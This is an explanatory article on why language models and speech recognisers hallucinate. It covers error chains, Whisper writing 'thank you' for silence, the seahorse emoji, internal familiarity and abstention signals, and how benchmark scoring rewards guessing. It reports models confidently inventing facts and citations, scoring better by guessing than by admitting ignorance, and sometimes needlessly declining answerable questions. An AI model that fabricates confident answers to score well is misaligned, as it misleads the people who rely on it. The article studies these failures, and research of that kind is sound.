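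The title makes larger models sound worse than they are. The rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% to 29% as model size increased. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives the rates after an unsupported claim, which are about 80% for the smallest model and 50% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model was more affected by its mistakes but still made fewer of them. The same is true over whole answers. On one set of questions, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end for the largest Qwen3 model, and from 63% to about 72% for the smallest.

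Errors could also cluster because some topics are harder than others. Chakrabarti therefore looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. But difficulty can also vary within an answer, for example when a biography moves from a famous event to an obscure one.

A further experiment gives better evidence of a causal chain. As a model wrote, Chakrabarti compared its next-token probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two differed greatly, the software lowered the probability of tokens they disagreed on unusually strongly, while keeping the average disagreement the same. Across six models, this cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. But the stronger model's probabilities also reflect its knowledge, so some of the improvement may come from that knowledge rather than from breaking the chain.

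The most useful result for detecting hallucinations is that the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then fell halfway back within one token. The model's disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. In the velmorite example, the uncertainty is visible at the word "Chile" and mostly gone afterwards, because the rest of the sentence is easy to predict.

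This affects detectors that rely on the model's own uncertainty. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a chain. These later claims were also nearly four times as common as the first ones.

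### Silence transcribed as "thank you"

Speech recognisers are a cleaner test than chatbots because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty. In OpenAI's Whisper, one part converts audio into numbers and another, the decoder, writes text token by token. The decoder is in effect a language model that also receives those numbers as input.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings of noises, animals, machines and silence. The model wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these transcripts and "thanks for watching" 10.3%. Others included "subtitles by the amara org community" and "hello everyone welcome to my channel". Barański and colleagues attribute many of the phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts.

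Whisper's choice of phrase depended only partly on the sound. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended recordings, Whisper usually wrote something different. It wrote text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips. Its use of a few stock phrases for many different sounds resembles the drift towards a constant guess, but the researchers did not examine whether the audio signal shrank inside the model.

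Other speech recognisers do this too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check transcripts of company earnings calls from seven systems, four of them versions of Whisper. On average, a system's ten most common hallucinated phrases accounted for 55% of its hallucinations, and for Nvidia's Parakeet they accounted for 83%. "You", "okay" and "thank you" were on every system's list. The researchers chose recordings on which the systems disagreed, so the results don't show how often hallucinations occur in ordinary calls.

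Whisper can report silence with a special "no speech" token it learned in training, as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) explain in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*. By default, the software compares that token's probability with a threshold of 0.6 to decide whether to discard the transcript. With this check on, large-v3 still produced text for 44% of the environmental sounds in one test. A "none of these" output doesn't help if the model gives it too little probability.

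The researchers raised the "no speech" probability without retraining Whisper. They compared the decoder's activity on sounds that led to false transcripts with its activity on sounds it correctly rejected, then removed the four directions in which the two differed most. The share of false transcripts fell from 44% to 1.5%, but Whisper now rejected 9.7% of the recordings in a separate set of real speech. A more cautious version made the change only when the original "no speech" probability was at least 0.05. It reduced the share of false transcripts to 8.4% and rejected 1.9% of the real speech.

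Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found a similar trade-off with training. One existing version of Whisper, trained on many recordings without speech, had learned to write less without learning to tell speech from silence. It wrote words for 17% of silent clips, compared with 60% for the model it came from. But when a synthetic voice spoke phrases such as "thank you for watching", it recovered only 41%, compared with 68% for the original.

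To solve this, Zolkepli trained large-v3 on both cases. One part of the training data paired silence, music and noise with empty transcripts. Another paired 22,845 synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent with their correct transcripts. Zolkepli also trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included the spoken phrases. Adding the phrases reduced false words on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and improved the transcription of spoken phrases in 32.

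In a small test of 42 silent clips, the best model wrote words for 1 clip (2.4%), down from 26 (61.9%). It also recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, it still wrote words for 47.8%, down from 99.9%. It became less accurate at ordinary transcription, with its average character error rate across 58 languages rising from 0.305 to 0.398.

### The missing seahorse emoji

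In 2025, people noticed that several chatbots insisted a seahorse emoji existed and then failed to produce it. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) confirms that Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included one.

A model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's output vector and the residual stream, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang that follows from this. To write "hello", the model has to build a residual stream that resembles the output vector for "hello". When it tries to write a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but no token matches that combination.

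A simplified example shows what happens next. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers, for "emoji", "sea" and "horse", and the model builds (2, 1, 1). The fish emoji has the output vector (1, 1, 0) and scores 3. The horse emoji, (1, 0, 1), also scores 3, and the ordinary word "seahorse", (0, 1, 1), scores 2. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. A seahorse emoji, (1, 1, 1), would have scored 4 and come first with 0.53. Because it doesn't exist, the other tokens share its probability, and the model writes a fish or a horse. (Real emoji often take several tokens, so the wrong choice can happen partway through one.)

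This explains why models output the wrong emoji, but not why they respond as if a seahorse emoji exists. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two suggestions by the researcher Theia Vogel. The training data may contain claims from the many people who wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, or models may generalize from the many other sea animals in Unicode. Unicode rejected a proposal for a seahorse emoji in 2018.

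The model then builds the rest of the answer on its first word. In Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji*, a poll of several models, GPT-5 answered "Yes" and added that the emoji had the code U+1F99F and dated from 2018. That is the code for the mosquito emoji. In another Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.5 also said yes and gave a year, but displayed a squid. It then wrote "Wait, let me reconsider", identified the squid correctly and concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji. The squid gave the model new evidence because it was now a token in the text that the model could recognise.

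Not every model makes this mistake, and a model that starts its answer with "No" doesn't have to produce a token for the seahorse. OpenAI's o3 answered no in the poll in which GPT-5 invented the code. In a third Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 said no, while GPT-5 again said yes. These are single answers, and another run might differ.

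## How models recognise the unfamiliar, and why they answer anyway

A model can answer familiar input and decline unfamiliar input only if its internal state differs between the two. Researchers have found such differences in many models, including some that never decline.

### Improbable input

The simplest sign that text is unfamiliar to a model is that the model gives it a low probability. As a model reads a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, so software can look up the probability of the token that actually came next. If that probability is p, the token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1/1,024 gives 10 bits.

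If tokens are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, a model that gives every token the same probability has a surprisal of log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, per token. Any other model has a higher surprisal on average, because raising the probability of some tokens lowers that of others. Forty random tokens therefore have an average total of at least 664 bits. A pretrained model's surprisal on ordinary text is far lower, so software could easily tell the random tokens from an English sentence.

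But improbable text, such as a password, part number or rare surname, can have a purpose. A password of 12 characters drawn at random from the 94 on a keyboard has about 79 bits of information (log₂ 94, or 6.6, per character). A user who asks for help with a settings file that contains a password wants the model to copy it exactly, not flag it as gibberish.

Invented names can look ordinary. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) compares the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities with 240 invented names, chosen so that the number of tokens would not reveal which were invented. Given one real and one invented name, a classifier that used only the letters picked the invented one at best 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used the internal activity of four language models scored 86% to 93%, while the entropy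 of the first token of the model's answer scored only 41% to 65%. The models' activity therefore contained information about the names that neither spelling nor uncertainty about the first token fully captured.

### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this kind of information. The researchers studied the model using a "replacement model", which swaps the second part of each layer for a component that does roughly the same job but is easier to interpret (*Circuit Tracing*). They can then trace how the active concepts affect each other and the next token.

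One example was the question of which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. Without the chat format, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

Concepts related to sports made Claude more likely to start that reply with the name of a sport, but "can't answer" concepts had a stronger effect on the first word, favouring an apology. The "can't answer" concepts are also active when Claude challenges a question's premise. Concepts that respond to almost any chat activate them, so Claude declines by default.

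The unfamiliar name strengthened this default. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general concept for first names activated concepts for unfamiliar names, which made the "can't answer" group more active.

When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, his name activated concepts specific to him. These activated more general concepts for known answers and known entities (people, places or things the model recognises), which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball".

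To test this explanation, the researchers activated the "known answer" concepts directly during the question about Batkin, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same concepts during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Activating the concepts for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The changes that did work had to be large compared with the concepts' normal activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

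### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

The same mechanism can explain a false citation. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

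For Batson, the "can't answer" concepts were active and the "known answer" concepts were not. Several "known answer" concepts were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these concepts, Claude eventually declined the question about Karpathy too.

Even weak recognition can be enough to make Claude answer, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the "can't answer" score starts at 4, an unfamiliar name adds 2, and recognising a name subtracts up to 6. Claude declines if the score is above 3. Batkin is unfamiliar, so his score is 4 + 2 = 6 and Claude declines. Jordan is fully recognised, so his score is 4 − 6 = −2 and Claude answers. If Claude recognises Karpathy half as strongly as Jordan, his score is 4 − 3 = 1, and Claude answers even if it can't recall any of his papers.

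This might also happen with nonsense questions. A request to calibrate the "pyloric resonance frequency" of a database contains several familiar terms. If these terms suppress the default, the model will answer even though their combination is meaningless. The researchers did not test such questions, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

### Models with a different default

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found concepts for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2. Brzezinka notes that changing the activity of these concepts could also change whether the chat version declined to answer.

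Some models seem to answer by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave three small models 784 factual questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All 147 were about recent events, and it typically declined them by citing its knowledge cutoff. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got 102 of them wrong. Kazei concludes that this model tries to answer unless something triggers an abstention, apparently a cue that the question is about recent events.

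Other models never decline to answer, even though their activity differs between real and invented names. Brzezinka asked four models about 240 of the real subjects and 80 of the invented ones, and collected five answers to each question. The second column shows how often a classifier using the model's activity picked the invented name from a pair.

| Model | Classifier picks the invented name | Declined, real subjects | Declined, invented subjects |
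|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| PLLuM-12B | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 87% | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% | 0% | 0% |

Bielik, a model trained for Polish, is the clearest case. Its familiarity score rose with a subject's Wikipedia page views. Its share of correct answers also rose, from 6% for the least-viewed tenth of subjects to 68% for the most-viewed tenth. Yet it answered every question, including those about people who don't exist.

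Gemma 4's abstentions only partly reflected its knowledge. It declined to answer 52% to 64% of the questions about real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of those about real cities, which looks more like a tendency to decline biographical questions than a lack of knowledge.

### The capital of Norlandia

If a model's activity distinguishes invented names from real ones, strengthening that difference might make the model decline to answer questions about the invented ones. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemma 2 2B in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, using 50 questions about invented subjects, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. Gemma made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented subjects, although from layer 5 onwards a simple classifier could separate the two sets perfectly by the model's activity.

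A name like Norlandia looks invented, which makes the perfect separation less impressive. The length of the stored vectors for a name's tokens, before any layer had processed them, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. But Gemma's activity also distinguished well-known real subjects from obscure ones, so it probably reflected more than how the names looked.

To test whether this signal affected the answer, Galeone and colleagues subtracted Gemma's average activity for real subjects from its average for invented ones. The resulting direction separated the two sets perfectly. Gemma declined to answer less often and made up more answers when more of this direction was added, even though the change moved its activity towards the average for invented subjects.

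Two other attempts had no useful effect. One sparse autoencoder concept was active for 88% of the invented subjects and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not make Gemma abstain more often. Switching off the 500 neurons in one layer that best distinguished invented subjects from real ones did not change Gemma's behaviour either.

For comparison, the researchers studied whether Gemma put formatting marks around JSON, a common data format. A single direction both detected and controlled this behaviour, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

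Galeone and colleagues had more success with a direction based on the output vectors of chosen words. It favoured cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". This direction also separated invented subjects from real ones. Adding it in the last six layers reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, and Gemma did not wrongly decline any of the 50 real questions.

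They then used another set of words to make a "refusal direction", which favoured openings such as "cannot" over ones such as "Yes". The cosine between this direction and the cautious one was 0.12, close to a right angle, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models use largely separate computations to detect invented subjects and to decline to answer.

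There is a simpler explanation for the cosine, which is that the two word lists overlap. The cautious direction uses five words on each side, with weights of 0.2 and −0.2. The refusal direction uses four on each side, with weights of 0.25 and −0.25. Both favour "I" and oppose "The", but they put "It" on opposite sides. If all the words had output vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the cosine would be

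(0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

This is close to the value for Gemma 2 2B. It would also explain why the cosine barely changed with chat training (0.1197 before and 0.1200 after), since it depends only on the output vectors of a few common words. The experiments that changed Gemma's activity are therefore better evidence than the cosine.

The researchers also mixed some of the refusal direction into the cautious one and tested the result on new questions. Abstentions rose from 40% to 73% for 30 obviously invented subjects, and from 13% to 60% for 30 more plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Wrongly declined real questions rose from 0 to 1 out of 55. However, in an earlier trial with 20 invented subjects, the mixture did only one question better than the cautious direction alone, so the mixing may have contributed little.

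### A familiarity signal that does change the answer

Two directions in a model's activations can be nearly at right angles and still affect the same behaviour. In Gemma 4 12B, Brzezinka found a direction for familiarity at layer 30 and another for declining to answer at layer 44, and the cosine between them was −0.14. The test used 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes.

Making the well-known athletes seem unfamiliar to Gemma raised its abstention rate from 24% to 100%. Making the others seem familiar lowered the rate from 73% to zero, and Gemma then wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Random directions of the same size never made it abstain in Polish, and often turned its output into nonsense.

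This may have worked better than the attempts with Gemma 2 because the change came earlier in the model. Brzezinka changed the activity at layer 30, which left more than a dozen layers to turn unfamiliarity into a decision to decline. Galeone and colleagues added their cautious direction in the last six of 26 layers, where little computation remains. The models were also trained differently, and Gemma 4 already declined many questions. Brzezinka kept adding the direction while Gemma wrote each token, so the experiment shows that familiarity can control the answer but does not show how much it normally does.

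### Abstention signals that come late

Alternatively, the signal to abstain may reach the output but be too weak. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information, so the study did not test invented names.

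Just before the model wrote its first token, the researchers calculated

Δ = (highest score of a token that begins an answer) − (highest score of a token that begins an abstention)

A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer. The sign of Δ matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time. On average, Δ was lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them. That share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

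Because each part of a model adds to the residual stream, Nguyen and colleagues could split Δ into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks. In one example from Qwen 3.5 4B, the late layers pushed towards abstention, but earlier layers had pushed more strongly towards answering. The final Δ was +3.25, and the model answered.

To find the parts that mattered, the researchers gave each one a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). An algorithm adjusted the dials to raise Δ for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. The researchers then added pressure to turn every dial up and, separately, to turn every dial down. They counted a part as affecting the decision if its dial resisted one of these pressures. About 5% of the parts in a typical model did, and those that favoured answering tended to come earlier than those that favoured abstaining.

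Removing the parts that favoured answering made the models answer more often, which doesn't fit the apparent competition between these parts and the ones that favour abstaining but act too late. It also made Δ much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing the same number of random parts had a smaller effect. The parts that favoured answering may therefore help a model recognise a question it can answer, much as Claude's "known answer" concepts do, instead of always pushing it to answer.

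Strengthening the abstention signals did not solve the problem either, because it made the models more cautious but no better at deciding when to abstain. They answered 20% of the unanswerable test questions, down from 30%, but declined 42% of the answerable ones, up from 32%, so the total number of mistakes hardly changed.

A small classifier that read the contributions separately made the right decision for 81% of the questions, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ. A similar classifier that read random parts of the models also reached only 69%. The relevant parts therefore contained information that the model partly lost when it added their contributions together.

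Most of this improvement came from fewer needless abstentions. The classifier wrongly declined 13% of the answerable questions, down from 32%. If there were equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the other figures imply, it still answered about 25% of the unanswerable ones, down from 30%. On two collections of questions it had not trained on, the classifier beat the sign of Δ by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

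### A cautious opening may still lead to an answer

Even when a push towards abstention works, it may change only the first few words. Kazei trained classifiers to predict, from a model's activity before the first token, whether it would decline or answer wrongly. Control classifiers were given only the question's text and details such as its topic. The classifiers that used the activity were more accurate than the best control by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the difference was only 2.2 points, which could be noise.

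Kazei then took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and, just before the first token, pushed the model's activity once in the direction that predicted declining to answer. The table gives the size of the push relative to the activity's typical size.

| Size of push | Reply opens like an abstention | Whole reply is an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
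| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

When the push was largest, every reply began with words such as "As of", but only 30% ended as abstentions, and most of the rest gave an answer. Forcing Qwen to begin with such words, without changing its activity, also produced abstentions about a third of the time, so the push seems to have done little more than set the opening words. Moderate pushes in random directions had no such effect.

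Pushing Qwen to answer questions it had declined mostly produced wrong answers. At the largest size tested, 77% of the replies were wrong, so Qwen had not known most of the answers it withheld. When Qwen was forced to open cautiously on questions it normally got right, about half its answers were still correct.

Gemma 2 2B responded more strongly. A very large push turned 87% of its wrong answers into abstentions. Pushes no larger than the activity itself turned 30% to 40% of them into abstentions, compared with 3% to 20% for pushes in random directions. Qwen graded all the replies in these tests, including its own, but a different model regraded the changed replies blind, and its grades supported the result.

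### When GPT-4o could choose to abstain

The results for GPT-4o look quite different. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked it 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens, which they had calibrated on a separate set of questions. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

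The less confident GPT-4o had been the first time, the more often it chose the fifth option. Confidence predicted this much better than the difficulty of the question or its wording did. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the results, with a slope of

−4.87 × q × (1 − q)

where q is the probability of abstaining. When q is 0.5, an extra 0.1 of confidence lowers it by about 12 percentage points. When q is 0.9, the same increase lowers it by only about 4 points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

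However, GPT-4o did not use its confidence very efficiently. Without the fifth option, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With that option, it got 300 right, got 134 wrong and abstained on 566. It gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, and the selective risk fell only from 36% to 31%. Its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 90% of the time, so abstaining only on its least confident answers should have worked much better.

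The evidence that confidence affects whether a model abstains comes from Gemma 3 27B, because the researchers had no access to GPT-4o's internal activity. They compared Gemma's activity for high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then used the difference to push its activity towards high or low confidence on 500 other questions. Without any push, the abstention rate was 28.2%. Strong pushes towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%, and strong pushes towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

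This evidence has a weakness. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so their direction may partly represent the choice to abstain. If so, it is not surprising that it changed how often Gemma abstained.

### Does offering the option explain the difference?

Offering abstention as an option probably made it easier. GPT-4o could abstain by writing the single digit 5, which was no harder to produce than any of the answers. The reply ended there, so it could not start cautiously and then drift into an answer, as Qwen's replies did. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one, and said it was "better to be safe than sorry". Gemma 2 was given no such encouragement when asked for the capital of Norlandia.

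But having the option to abstain doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Llama 3.1 70B, given the same option, abstained only 4% of the time, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Wording mattered too. An instruction to abstain below a given level of confidence worked for GPT-4o but had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers tried 20 other versions and used the one that worked best.

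Some models decline to answer even when the prompt doesn't offer that option. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, and Galeone and colleagues found that the tiny Llama 3.2 1B declined all their questions about invented subjects. The cosine similarity between Llama's cautious and refusal directions was 0.20, about as low as in the models that made up answers.

The experiments also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the option to abstain. GPT-4o is far larger than most of the other models, and it chose among answers to real questions instead of writing about invented subjects. A direct test would be to ask the same model about Norlandia twice, once with the plain question and once with "unknown" allowed as a one-word reply. Repeating this while changing the model's familiarity signal would show whether the signal has more influence when the model can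 abstain in one word.

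## Why pretraining and scoring reward guessing

Whether a model acts on its internal signs of unfamiliarity depends partly on what its training rewarded. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both pretraining and later training favour guessing. Pretraining leads a model to make false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training could remove these errors, but developers judge their models mostly by tests that give no points for "I don't know", so a model can only score by guessing when it is unsure.

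Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their first example is the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. In April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, with new experiments, in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

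### From writing to judging

The argument about pretraining compares writing true text with the easier task of judging whether a given text is true. All the plausible texts a model might write fall into either a set V of valid texts or a set E of errors. The model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability of the texts in E.

In the judging task, half of the texts come from the training distribution and are all valid. The other half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as a judge. The researchers count a text as "judged valid" if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as "judged invalid" otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of wrong judgements ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

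err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and their share of the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of wrong judgement. The model writes each error above the cut-off with probability greater than 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

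The other kind is a valid text below the cut-off. Suppose such texts make up 30% of the training distribution. They add 15 percentage points to err_iiv, because only half of the judging task is training text. A calibrated model also gives about 30% of its probability to texts below the cut-off. Valid texts receive little of that, at most |V|/|E| in total, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest, nearly 30%, goes to errors.

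For a birthday, the bound is almost exact. Suppose a model names the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data, and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as invalid. This is wrong only for the valid half of the task, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the true error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

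Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the texts above the cut-off too much total probability, scaling all their probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements. This kind of calibration requires no knowledge, since the model that gave every date the same probability was also calibrated in this way.

A program can avoid errors by giving up this calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very badly. They therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. A chat model that abstains when unsure also departs from the training text, but its confidence can still match its accuracy.

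### Facts that appear only once

The next step is to estimate how many facts a model has never seen. Alan Turing's method for such problems is to count the items that appear exactly once in a sample. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people whose birthday appears only once, the chance that the next statement will be about someone new is about 20%.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

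err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The proof uses the fact that the training text contains no information about the birthday of a person it doesn't mention. Someone might as well draw the right date after training has finished, so on these people no judge can do better than a coin toss.

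The number of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many others are missing from it, but the model does not necessarily get the facts that appear once wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated learner that memorises every date it has seen, even once, and guesses the rest. Its error rate is close to the lower bound, so the bound could not be much higher.

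Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, as the same learner shows. It gives this reply exactly as often as the text does, whether or not it has the answer. If 10% of the text's answers about a certain person's birthday are "I don't know", the learner gives that reply 10% of the time and names a random date the other 90%, although it never has the information needed to answer.

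Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The full formula guarantees this only for very large training sets. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million.

The theorem also assumes, for simplicity, that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one right answer and one way of writing it, and that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher because real data break these assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover nonsense questions, which have no right answer.

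It fits some everyday observations. Training text mentions the capitals of countries many times, and models rarely get them wrong. But models often invent academic references, even though most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this instead to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. Letter counting is another exception. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it reads as four tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

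*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) introduced the idea of using facts that appear once. It did not model prompts or "I don't know" answers, and it did not cover training after pretraining. The 2025 paper, which Kalai and Vempala also co-wrote, adds all three. It also derives the earlier bound from the judging task, which covers errors with other causes, such as the letter counting.

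The earlier paper also had an odd definition of a fact. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the definition included any statement that belonged to the source of the training documents, whether or not it was true. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it wrote something not in Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer theorem partly avoids this problem, because its set E can contain only real falsehoods, but it still assumes that the training text is entirely true.

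### What a guess is worth

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can never lower the score. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average. A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guessed 3,650 unknown birthdays would score about 10 points more than one that said it didn't know.

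Two OpenAI models show the effect on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and did not answer the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower score in the first test came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

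A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Choose a threshold t, the confidence a model should have before it answers, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds.)

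| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score if 60% likely to be right | Average score if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Abstaining scores 0 in every row. An equivalent scoring system gives 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error.

### Ten benchmarks

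Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular rankings in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), programming tasks (SWE-bench) and the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly made-up answer.

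Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence, not at random. Abstaining also barely matters for one of the nine, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about length and punctuation. Some less prominent tests did reward abstention, and AA-Omniscience, which appeared a few months later, deducts a point for each error. But the survey supports its main claim that the best-known benchmarks gave models no credit for admitting ignorance.

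### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

The survey doesn't establish that these tests make models guess. Benchmarks are not usually part of training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they influence models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose their data, model designs and training methods.

They illustrate this with a simple precaution against hallucination. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree and abstains otherwise. The table compares the average scores per question with and without this check.

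| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 1 and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
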